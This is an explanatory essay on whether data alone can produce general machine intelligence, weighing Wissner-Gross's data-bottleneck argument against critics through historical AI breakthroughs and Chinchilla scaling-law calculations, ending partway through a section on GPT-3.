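# Can big data alone produce general machine intelligence? The data-bottleneck argument, its critics and the ten-year estimates

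## What does it mean to say that data is the bottleneck?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the online science magazine Edge, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote that datasets, not algorithms, "might be the key limiting factor" on the way to human-level AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, also writing in Edge that year, doubted in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* that big data was bringing machines any closer to understanding language or reasoning about the world.

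Wissner-Gross mainly asked what the field was short of, while Marcus asked whether more of it would achieve the field's goal. Knowing what goes into a learning program helps keep these questions apart.

### Three inputs

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, Ben Buchanan summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

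Nobody knows how to write down a rule for telling whether a photograph shows a cat, because cats turn up curled, half hidden, or black on a black sofa. So a developer who wants a program to do this gathers thousands of photographs and labels each one "cat" or "no cat". These labeled photographs are the data. The algorithm is the procedure that learns from them. In current systems it is nearly always a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of brightness values, multiplies and adds in each layer, and outputs one number, such as 0.3, meaning a 30 percent chance of a cat. If the picture did show a cat, the training procedure works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have brought the answer closer to 1, and adjusts it in that direction.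 It then repeats this with the next photograph. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, ran a well-known version of this without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network of a billion parameters on 1,000 machines for three days. Instead of predicting labels, the network was trained to encode each frame and then rebuild it from the code. Some of its units came to respond to cat faces and some to human bodies. The best unit for human faces distinguished them from other objects with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for answering "no face" every time.

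When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face, accuracy dropped to 72.5 percent. When they used one layer instead of nine, the best unit reached 71 percent. Cutting the data and simplifying the algorithm therefore reduced accuracy by about the same amount. They suspected that limited compute partly explained why earlier researchers had not found such units, since those researchers had shrunk their datasets and models so that training would finish in a reasonable time. If that is right, earlier researchers had access to enough images but lacked the compute to use them.

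### How a language model learns

Much of the current argument about data concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, it may read "unbelievable" as "un", "believe" and "able" (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026).

The first and broadest stage of training is pre-training. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. No one has to label anything, because the next token is already in the text. For GPT-3, the 2020 model that CSET uses as its example, OpenAI collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and trained around 175 billion parameters on the result. Pre-training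 now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors.

A model's error falls so regularly with more parameters and training data that researchers can predict it from those two quantities, using a formula called a scaling law. Better methods and cleaner datasets also lower the error. An improvement that achieves the same error with a third of the compute has a compute multiplier of three.

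After pre-training, developers refine the model, and much of that work is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic check built in. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the RL environment industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a copy of the Airbnb website in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model clicks and types to navigate the site, and a grader checks its final answer.

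Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can recognize cats after seeing three of them is more sample efficient than a network that needs thousands of photographs. Whether there is "not enough data" therefore depends on the algorithm, since the same set of photographs can be far too small for one and ample for another. A developer may be able to fix a shortage either by collecting more data or by making the algorithm more sample efficient.

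### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The bottleneck claim is that a shortage of suitable data limits AI progress more than a shortage of methods or computing power does. The sufficiency claim is that known methods would produce general intelligence if they had enough of the right data.

A bakery with hot ovens, plenty of yeast and three idle bakers can't make bread until flour arrives. Flour is the bottleneck, so each new sack lets the bakery make more bread. But flour alone isn't enough, and a delivery to an empty building would produce no bread. Even in the working bakery, extra flour stops helping once the yeast runs out.

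Suppose a system's performance depends on data, methods and compute. The bottleneck claim is that somewhat more data would improve performance today more than somewhat better methods or somewhat more compute would. The sufficiency claim is that performance would reach general intelligence if data kept growing, with compute to match, while methods stayed as they are. Performance can rise steeply with more data at first and still level off far below that goal. So even a long record of gains from bigger datasets is good evidence about how much more data would help now, but much weaker evidence about how high performance could eventually go.

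Even if the right data exists and known methods can use it, progress could still be delayed until someone can afford the necessary computers.

Wissner-Gross's Edge essay is mostly a case for the bottleneck claim, but at one point it leans towards the claim that data is sufficient. He suggested that "we might already possess the algorithms and hardware" for machines to write long creative works, sit standard examinations or pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), if someone trained them on the right datasets. These are particular skills, not general intelligence. Marcus conceded more than his title suggests. In his view, the algorithms of 2016 went back to the 1980s, and what had changed was the data and the size of the machines. Both men could be right if data drove the progress of those years but will not be enough for general intelligence.

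### Three ways to be short of data

"More data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), uses a breakdown that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is more of the same: more pages of Wikipedia, or more coding exercises at the level of difficulty the developer already has.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills better, such as step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems that experts have checked. Throwing out the bad examples counts too.
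- **Coverage** is data on skills or knowledge that the collection lacks altogether, for instance how to operate the machines in a factory.

As an example of a coverage gap, Davidson notes that a collection may hold thousands of finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows an analyst building one.

For the cat program, a quantity problem means too few photographs, and a quality problem means blurred photographs or careless labels. If every photograph shows a cat in daylight, the program has a coverage problem, and another million daylight photographs may help little. The YouTube experiment without faces also had a coverage problem, since the network still had its billion parameters and its machines but no longer had the pictures of faces it most needed.

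A developer can have far more text than it can use and still lack coverage. Davidson's example is AI research, where code is abundant but there is much less data that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments to run. Many of the failures that Marcus described in 2016 were also gaps in coverage, such as driverless cars that coped with Palo Alto in clear weather but struggled in snow. The distinction between quantity and coverage matters because people often discuss data shortages as if they were all about quantity. The phrase "data wall" gives that impression. USCC defines it as the point where models stop improving much because developers have largely used up the available data or it no longer adds enough value.

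### What counts as data

The meaning of "data" has broadened since 2016. For many applications then, it meant labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or an X-ray that a doctor had marked for a tumour. Marcus pointed out that more interesting labels were expensive. Almost anyone could transcribe speech for a small fee, but pairing sentences with their meanings took a linguist. Pre-training avoided that cost by using ordinary web text, which needs no labels.

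Developers then began to pay for data that wasn't on the web. Davidson's Forethought essay gives several examples, including OpenAI, which has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to copy. Firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human labels, now also sell RL environments. Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is generated by a model or program rather than by people.

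Calling an environment data is odd, because an environment is software that produces new experience each time a model uses it, whereas a photograph records something that happened. Producing that experience takes compute, and what the environment yields also depends on the model. With the usual methods, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because there is nothing to compare. Still, using "data" this broadly is not new. Wissner-Gross counted a collection of more than fifty Atari games among his datasets.

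The sufficiency claim becomes more plausible but less informative as the meaning of "data" broadens. If "data" means only labelled photographs and sentences, the claim is bold and probably false. It is much easier to believe if "data" also includes text, expert demonstrations and a simulated version of every job, with a reliable grader for each. In the extreme case, the data would be a table that pairs every possible question with the right answer. Any program that can look things up would then answer every question correctly, but no one would conclude that data had produced intelligence, because the intelligence went into making the table.

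RL environments fall somewhere between the photograph and the table. If people must build a workplace and a grader for each trade, a fair share of the skill comes from the builders. Davidson replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so a model can end up better than the people who wrote its exercises. That seems right for mathematics and much of programming, but less obvious for work in which experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

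The claimed bottleneck also shifts. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the hard part was managing experts and keeping up the quality of the tasks, not finding the experts. This is a shortage of data only in a loose sense, and it could equally be called a shortage of skilled labour.

### What counts as general intelligence

The other loosely defined term in the sufficiency claim is "general intelligence", also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI. Broadly, it means the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly any intellectual task a person can. Measuring or forecasting it takes a more specific definition, and such definitions differ widely in what they require.

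Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests of people to score ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, with ten points for each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. They state that their definition covers human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

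*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. No living person meets the performance requirement. A system could score 100 percent on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues and still fail this definition because it was mediocre at tax law.

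The two standards require different things of data. The institute's standard largely requires broad coverage, because it includes the working knowledge of every office trade, much of which nobody has written down. The educated-adult standard requires less knowledge, but it includes the ability to keep storing new memories. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that ability, while the mathematics score rose from four points for GPT-4 to the full ten for GPT-5. The lack of progress on memory looks more like the result of a missing mechanism than of missing data, though two models are thin evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that *A Definition of AGI* also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

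*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not really general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to measuring sample efficiency. By that standard, a system that needed an enormous dataset for each new skill would count as unintelligent however well it performed afterwards, and giving it more data would not change that.

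## Did datasets set the pace of past breakthroughs?

Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the methods and datasets behind six famous AI successes and found that the datasets were much newer. By 2016, other researchers had been saying for about fifteen years that their field put too much work into algorithms and too little into data, and a few had run experiments. The experiments come first here because an experimenter can hold the method fixed and change only the data, which is impossible with historical cases.

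### From a million words to a billion

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tried to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft by training it on far more text. The program had to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". As in pre-training, nobody had to label the text by hand, because the word that was blanked out was the answer. Even so, earlier researchers had trained on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion, trained four simple learners on larger and larger portions, and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal.

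Accuracy was still climbing at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five learners and found that the worst of them, given about 20 million words, beat the best one given a million. A crude learner that only counts which words appear next to the blank was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so researchers who compared learners on small collections had probably been choosing the wrong ones.

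They also read through a sample of the mistakes that one learner still made after training on a billion words, to see which ones more text would not fix. In 57 percent, an informative word had never appeared in training, so more text might help. In another 42 percent, the nearby words did not settle which word was right, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your" fits the neighbouring words about as well. The learner looked only at nearby words, so it needed a better method to fix these mistakes.

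Having correct labels for free also mattered. Banko and Brill started with a million correctly labelled words and had a committee of ten learners label the rest, keeping only the unanimous answers. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent, then fell to 95.9 percent as they added more. With correct labels throughout, a billion words gave 98.8 percent. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even the estimated frequencies of some single words had not stabilised after a billion words, and concluded that researchers had to pay attention to the statistical model too.

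### Web text and photographs

The best-known statement of the data-first view is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 opinion article by three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had done better than easier-looking tasks, such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, which had already produced millions of worked examples. Few people outside linguistics label parts of speech in their work, so someone has to pay for every example.

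"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" claimed that simple models with a lot of data always beat elaborate models with less. Most of its evidence was a series of examples. The most striking was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the hole with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. Some tasks do seem to have a threshold amount of data below which an algorithm works badly.

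The advice Halevy and his coauthors gave about methods has held up less well. They recommended learning from unlabelled text, as pre-training does, but they also recommended relying on the words themselves rather than on abstract representations that a program works out on its own, because these were hard to learn or check. Neural language models are built on such representations. Halevy and his coauthors had called the web's text a possible basis for complete models of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data", which turned out to be hard.

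Researchers had to build the dataset for pictures. Fei-Fei Li's group began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 and continued it at Stanford. They took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English nouns, collected photographs for each noun from image search engines, and paid online workers to confirm what each photograph showed. ImageNet had 3.2 million images when they presented it in 2009 and later grew to about 14 million. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to neural networks.

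The dataset then stayed the same size for years while the networks grew. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of more data, using an internal Google collection of 300 million images, about 250 times the size of the contest set. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. They trained a 101-layer network on this collection, trained it further on ImageNet, and compared it with the same network trained on ImageNet alone. The best guess of the network trained on both was right 79.2 percent of the time, against 77.5 percent for the other. Performance on finding objects in a scene rose with the logarithm of the number of images, the same pattern that Banko and Brill had seen for words.

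More data helped despite the bad labels, but 250 times as many images raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.7 percentage points. Only large networks benefited fully from the extra images. In object detection, they added about 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.9 for a 50-layer one. Training ran for two months on 50 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once), and the team stopped less than halfway through the planned schedule because they ran out of time.

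### The six cases

Wissner-Gross's Edge essay opens with the often-repeated story that in 1967 two founders of AI expected to solve computer vision in one summer. The story goes back to a July 1966 memo by Seymour Papert at MIT. Papert planned for summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system, beginning with programs to separate likely objects from background. The plan was far too optimistic, but it did not promise to solve vision. After telling the story, Wissner-Gross asks what took so long and answers with six cases.

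| Advance | Method, and its age at the time | Dataset, and its age at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts, 3 years |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under 1 year |
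| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | More than fifty Atari games, 2 years |

On average, the methods were 18.2 years old and the datasets 2.7. In every row the method is at least seven years older than the dataset, so the gap in the averages doesn't depend on any single case. Wissner-Gross hypothesized that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused in the literature until someone assembles a large, high-quality dataset and tunes them for current hardware. If so, he suggested, prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

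The Edge essay seems to have drawn no detailed published rebuttal. A summary on the data-science site KDnuggets repeated its averages without testing them, then asked about the risks of trusting data too much. Others have since made a similar argument with newer examples. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), Jack Morris ties each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before: ImageNet for image recognition, web text for language models, human ratings for chatbots, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers for the reasoning models of 2024. He writes that the underlying methods arguably all existed by the 1990s.

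The tenfold speed-up does not follow even if the averages are right. They measure how quickly success came once a dataset existed and leave out the time it took to make it. A field that shifted its effort from algorithms to data would also have to spend time making the datasets.

### What the averages hide

All six cases are successes. To learn whether new datasets produce breakthroughs, one would also have to count the large datasets that produced none. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier group that trained on 100 million photographs from Flickr and found that performance at detecting objects levelled off. Sun and colleagues thought the noisy labels and narrow source were partly to blame, but put more weight on the earlier group's small networks. If they are right, the large dataset came first and still needed a better method, the reverse of Wissner-Gross's pattern. A list of breakthroughs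 would omit such a dataset until someone succeeded with it.

The way researchers measure progress is also a reason to expect famous advances to involve recent datasets. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), researchers have mostly compared algorithms on public challenge datasets, abandoning easy ones for harder ones. An advance therefore tends to make the news as a record on the current challenge, which is usually a few years old. The lag between a dataset's release and a breakthrough would be short even if a lack of data had never delayed progress.

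Wissner-Gross also dates methods from an early ancestor but datasets from the version the winners used. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM used copies updated in 2010, although Wikipedia began in 2001 and Project Gutenberg, another source, in 1971. By the same rule, Watson's learning method would date from IBM's last revision of it. Changing only Watson's dataset date, to Wikipedia's launch, raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 years to 4.2.

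The words "a variant of" appear in five of his six cases and obscure substantial changes to the algorithms. Textbook Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, but an Atari screen can show far more pictures than any table could hold. DeepMind replaced the table with a convolutional network that estimates the values from the pixels, and had to add techniques to keep the training stable, such as replaying old experience in random order. Given the same games, the 1992 algorithm would not have learned to play them. This fits a remark in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that new capabilities are probably a larger part of algorithmic progress than doing old tasks with less compute.

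The Atari collection is also an environment, not a record of skilled play. Its games were already about thirty years old in 2013, when convenient software for testing programs on them appeared.

The hypothesis mentions hardware only in passing, and the comparison has no column for it, although an old method may have needed faster machines to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers have to fit a new algorithm to existing hardware, and that some improvements show their full effect only in large training runs. A good idea can therefore look mediocre for years to people with small computers. AlexNet shows why timing can be weak evidence of what caused a breakthrough. According to the dates in *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (Yuksel and Yilmazer, 2025), when AlexNet won, training on GPUs was three years old, ImageNet was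 two years old, and dropout, a technique that stops a network from memorizing its examples, was new. If the newest ingredient is the one that had been missing, the credit goes to an algorithm. Yuksel and Yilmazer conclude from fifteen years of such milestones that access to data was the main driver, but they too chose the milestones afterwards, and they give methods and hardware a large part in their account of each one.

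### Two of the cases up close

Deep Blue is the weakest of the six examples. Its engineers summarized 700,000 games position by position and gave a bonus to moves that grandmasters had often played, with more weight for strong players and recent games. Occasionally the bonus was so large that the machine moved without calculating. The bonuses helped in the opening, where records of past games are richest. After that, Deep Blue relied mainly on chips designed for chess to search ahead and on largely hand-set rules to judge positions.

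Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, examined up to about 700,000 chess positions a second in 1988. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second in 1997, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001). Schaeffer credits the success of game-playing programs to a better understanding of the games, algorithmic insights and faster hardware, and does not mention data. The project's schedule also suggests that data did not set the pace. The team had hoped to have a machine with 1,000 chess processors ready for Kasparov by 1992, which proved far too ambitious for three people. If the game collection dates from 1991, it was ready in time for that match, and the team spent the next six years mostly on the machine.

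GoogLeNet looks like a much better case for Wissner-Gross because nobody doubts that ImageNet mattered, but programs in the yearly ImageNet contest improved without more training images. Every entrant had the same images, so the contest comes close to an experiment that holds data fixed while everything else varies. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the program's five guesses. The 2011 winner, which used hand-designed visual features, was wrong about 26 percent of the time. In 2012 AlexNet cut this to about 16 percent using only the contest's images, while the runner-up's error rate was still 26 percent. GoogLeNet reached 6.7 percent in 2014 with the same 1.2 million images.

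The fall in error from 26 percent to 6.7 percent came entirely from better methods and more compute. ImageNet made this progress visible, and researchers could hardly have trained such large networks without it. But the dataset only determined how early the breakthrough could happen. If it had determined the actual date, the breakthrough would have come in 2010.

The speech case depends on which result counts as the advance. In 1994 programs could do well on carefully read newspaper text, which is quite different from ordinary talk. Microsoft did not claim to match professional transcribers on telephone conversations until 2016, using quite recent neural network designs and training recordings that were mostly more than ten years old. If the 2016 result is the advance, the dataset is older than much of the method.

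### GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2

Three later systems test the pattern on cases that Wissner-Gross could not have picked.

GPT-3, released in 2020, is built on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the network weigh every earlier word in a passage directly when predicting the next one. The largest part of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit has collected since 2008. When GPT-3 came out, the archive was about twelve years old and the Transformer was three. But OpenAI used pages from 2016 to 2019, so the dataset would count as one year old by Wissner-Gross's rule.

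A stronger objection comes from his own table, which shows that Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text in 2005. OpenAI collected almost a trillion words for GPT-3 before filtering. The comparison is rough because the web of 2005 was poorer material, with a far smaller Wikipedia and much less program code. Still, Google had more raw text than OpenAI later gathered and some of the best engineers in the world, and it produced good translation but nothing like GPT-3. Its language models then mostly stored how often short sequences of words occurred. More text made those counts more accurate, but counts of five-word sequences can't capture what a paragraph is about.

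Morris would reply that if nobody had invented the Transformer, some other design would have worked instead. He points to researchers who spent about a year adjusting a quite different architecture until it did about as well as a Transformer on the same data, and he takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. But both designs were modern and well tuned, so the result doesn't show that designs from 2005 would have done as well. His fourth case has a similar weakness, since calculators and compilers had been around for decades before anyone used them to train a reasoning model. They became useful for training only once models were good enough to pass the checks some of the time.

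AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, had no dataset. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules and began by playing random moves. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore promising lines of play, and it usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the actual winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

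After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second copy of the network on human games. This copy was better at predicting human experts' moves but lost to the self-taught one. Human data had been a useful shortcut for AlphaGo, but it seems to have later limited how well the program could play.

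The self-played games are data in a sense, but their supply was not a bottleneck, because DeepMind could generate as many as its computers allowed. The only outside input was the rules of Go, which are more than two thousand years old. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that wherever a good enough simulator exists, collecting more data only takes more or faster compute. Go is an ideal case because its rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. The result is weak evidence about fields where no program can tell a good outcome from a bad one.

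AlphaFold 2, by contrast, is in some ways the best example of data mattering. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and in late 2020 it won an international prediction contest with results that often came close to laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that began in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Laboratory scientists had worked out these structures one at a time, and a single one could take years.

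AlphaFold 2 needed the archive to learn from. But DeepMind had also won the previous contest, in 2018, with an earlier AlphaFold and a very similar archive. Between the two contests, DeepMind redesigned the network almost completely, and its typical score on the hardest class of proteins rose from about 60 to 87 out of 100. The published version of AlphaFold 2 learned from structures released before May 2018, so newly measured proteins can't explain much of the jump.

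### How much depends on the dating rule

AlphaFold 2 adapted the Transformer's way of weighing inputs, so its method, like GPT-3's, can be dated from the Transformer. With both methods dated this way and their datasets dated from first release, the methods in the eight cases with a dataset were 14.4 years old on average, and the datasets 9.6. Most of the change comes from the Protein Data Bank alone. Giving every ingredient two dates, one for an early ancestor and one for the latest important part or version, helps show the effect of the dating rule.

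| Advance | Method: early ancestor | Method: latest important part | Data: first release | Data: version used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 1984 | 1984 | 1991 | 1991 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 1983 | 1988 (deeper search of forced moves) | 1991 | 1991 |
| Google translation, 2005 | 1988 | 2003 (translating whole phrases) | 1998 (Google's web index) | 2005 |
| Watson, 2011 | 1991 | 2010 (IBM's DeepQA design) | 2001 (Wikipedia) | 2010 |
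| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 1989 | 2014 (its own layer design) | 2009 | 2010 |
| Atari player, 2015 | 1992 | 2013 (deep Q-network) | 2013 | 2013 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1959 (self-taught checkers program) | 2017 (its own training loop) | none | none |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 2003 (neural language model) | 2017 (Transformer) | 2008 | 2019 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 1988 (neural networks for protein structure) | 2020 (its own network) | 1971 | 2018 |

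Some of these choices are debatable, and another historian of the field would date several of them a few years earlier or later. The medians below leave out AlphaGo Zero because it had no dataset to which a date could be assigned. The median is the middle value, so one very old archive cannot inflate it.

| Dating rule | Median age of method | Median age of data |
|---|---|---|
| Early method, latest data (Wissner-Gross's rule) | 18.5 years | 2 years |
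| Early method, early data | 18.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Latest method, latest data | 2 years | 2 years |
| Latest method, early data | 2 years | 6.5 years |

The pattern holds up well under his own rule, even with cases from after 2016. Treating both datasets and methods as generously as he treats methods shrinks the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of three. Treating both as he treats datasets removes the gap, and the remaining rule reverses it. Eight cases are weak evidence anyway, but the larger problem is that the result depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of rule.

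Better dates wouldn't solve this, because the ingredients of a breakthrough rarely arrive one at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers a far larger set of models and faces the same problem. Researchers have tended to introduce better algorithms and greater scale together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Separating them takes experiments that vary one while holding the other constant.

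### Where data did hold things up

Wissner-Gross has good grounds for saying that ideas often exist long before the conditions they need to work. Neural networks for images, learning by self-play and next-word prediction all had long histories before they succeeded. Suitable data was one of those conditions. It was indispensable for object recognition and protein structure, and people did years of dull, deliberate work to supply it. In both fields, though, the decisive improvement came after the data was already available.

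Evidence that doesn't depend on the lags also supports his complaint that attention, funding and careers had gone more to algorithms than to datasets. Banko and Brill noticed that the typical training collection in papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora did not grow between 1995 and 2000, while the web grew rapidly. Sixteen years after their paper, Sun and colleagues found image researchers still training ever deeper networks on the same million photographs. In both fields, a small team got an immediate improvement by training on far more data, which hardly anyone had tried. That is good evidence that researchers had neglected data, and that for a while it was the easiest thing to improve. It is weaker evidence that data was their main shortage, since Banko and Brill's billion words were already available.

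## How much of recent progress comes from data?

Banko and Brill kept their learning algorithms the same and trained them on more text. Researchers have since done this with hundreds of language models, and the results are regular enough for a short formula to describe them. That formula covers only the amount of text. The contribution of better text is harder to measure, and two careful attempts, from 2025 and 2026, seem at first to contradict each other.

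### What more text does to a model

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent, compared with about 18 percent at a loss of 1.7.

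They fitted this scaling law to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. The other symbols are constants:

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is 1.69 in the published fit. It isn't zero, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will go on.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. A is 406.4 and sets the size of this term. The exponent a is about 0.34 and sets how fast the term shrinks as the model grows.
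- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. B is 410.7, and the exponent b is about 0.28.

The best-known model from this work, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the parameter term is 0.084 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94.

If Chinchilla had trained on ten times as much text, the data term would have shrunk by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9, from 0.163 to 0.086, and the loss would have fallen to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.04 more. Shrinking the data term to a tenth of its original 0.163 would take roughly 3,700 times as much text as Chinchilla used.

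A developer who is short of text might use a bigger model instead. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget a bigger model must train on less text. At the best split, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1 percent more text. Otherwise, shifting compute from one to the other would lower the loss further. At that split, a times the parameter term equals b times the data term, so the parameter term is b/a, or 0.82, times the data term.

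If a model at this point has a data term of 0.10, its parameter term is 0.082. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can rise to 0.182 without changing the loss. A data term 1.82 times as large corresponds to 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, so even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the text to do equally well. In general, the text requirement falls by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, rounds the 8.5 to 10 and argues that bigger models therefore can't close the far wider gap in sample efficiency between machines and people.

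The constants have changed since 2022, but the two results have changed little. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding b to 0.28 had made the fit worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web text.

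| Fit | a | b | Ten times the text divides the data term by | Unlimited parameters divide the text needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

The form of the equation is a bigger worry than the constants. The second example works only because the equation adds the parameter and data terms. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact, and it mostly predicts held-out results better, so the limit of 7 or 8 may not hold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the original formula to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

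### Short of text, or not using it?

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the published formula, its parameter term was 0.06 and its data term was 0.25, so ten times the text would have lowered its loss more than three times as much as ten times the parameters. The bottleneck claim therefore seems almost literally true for GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

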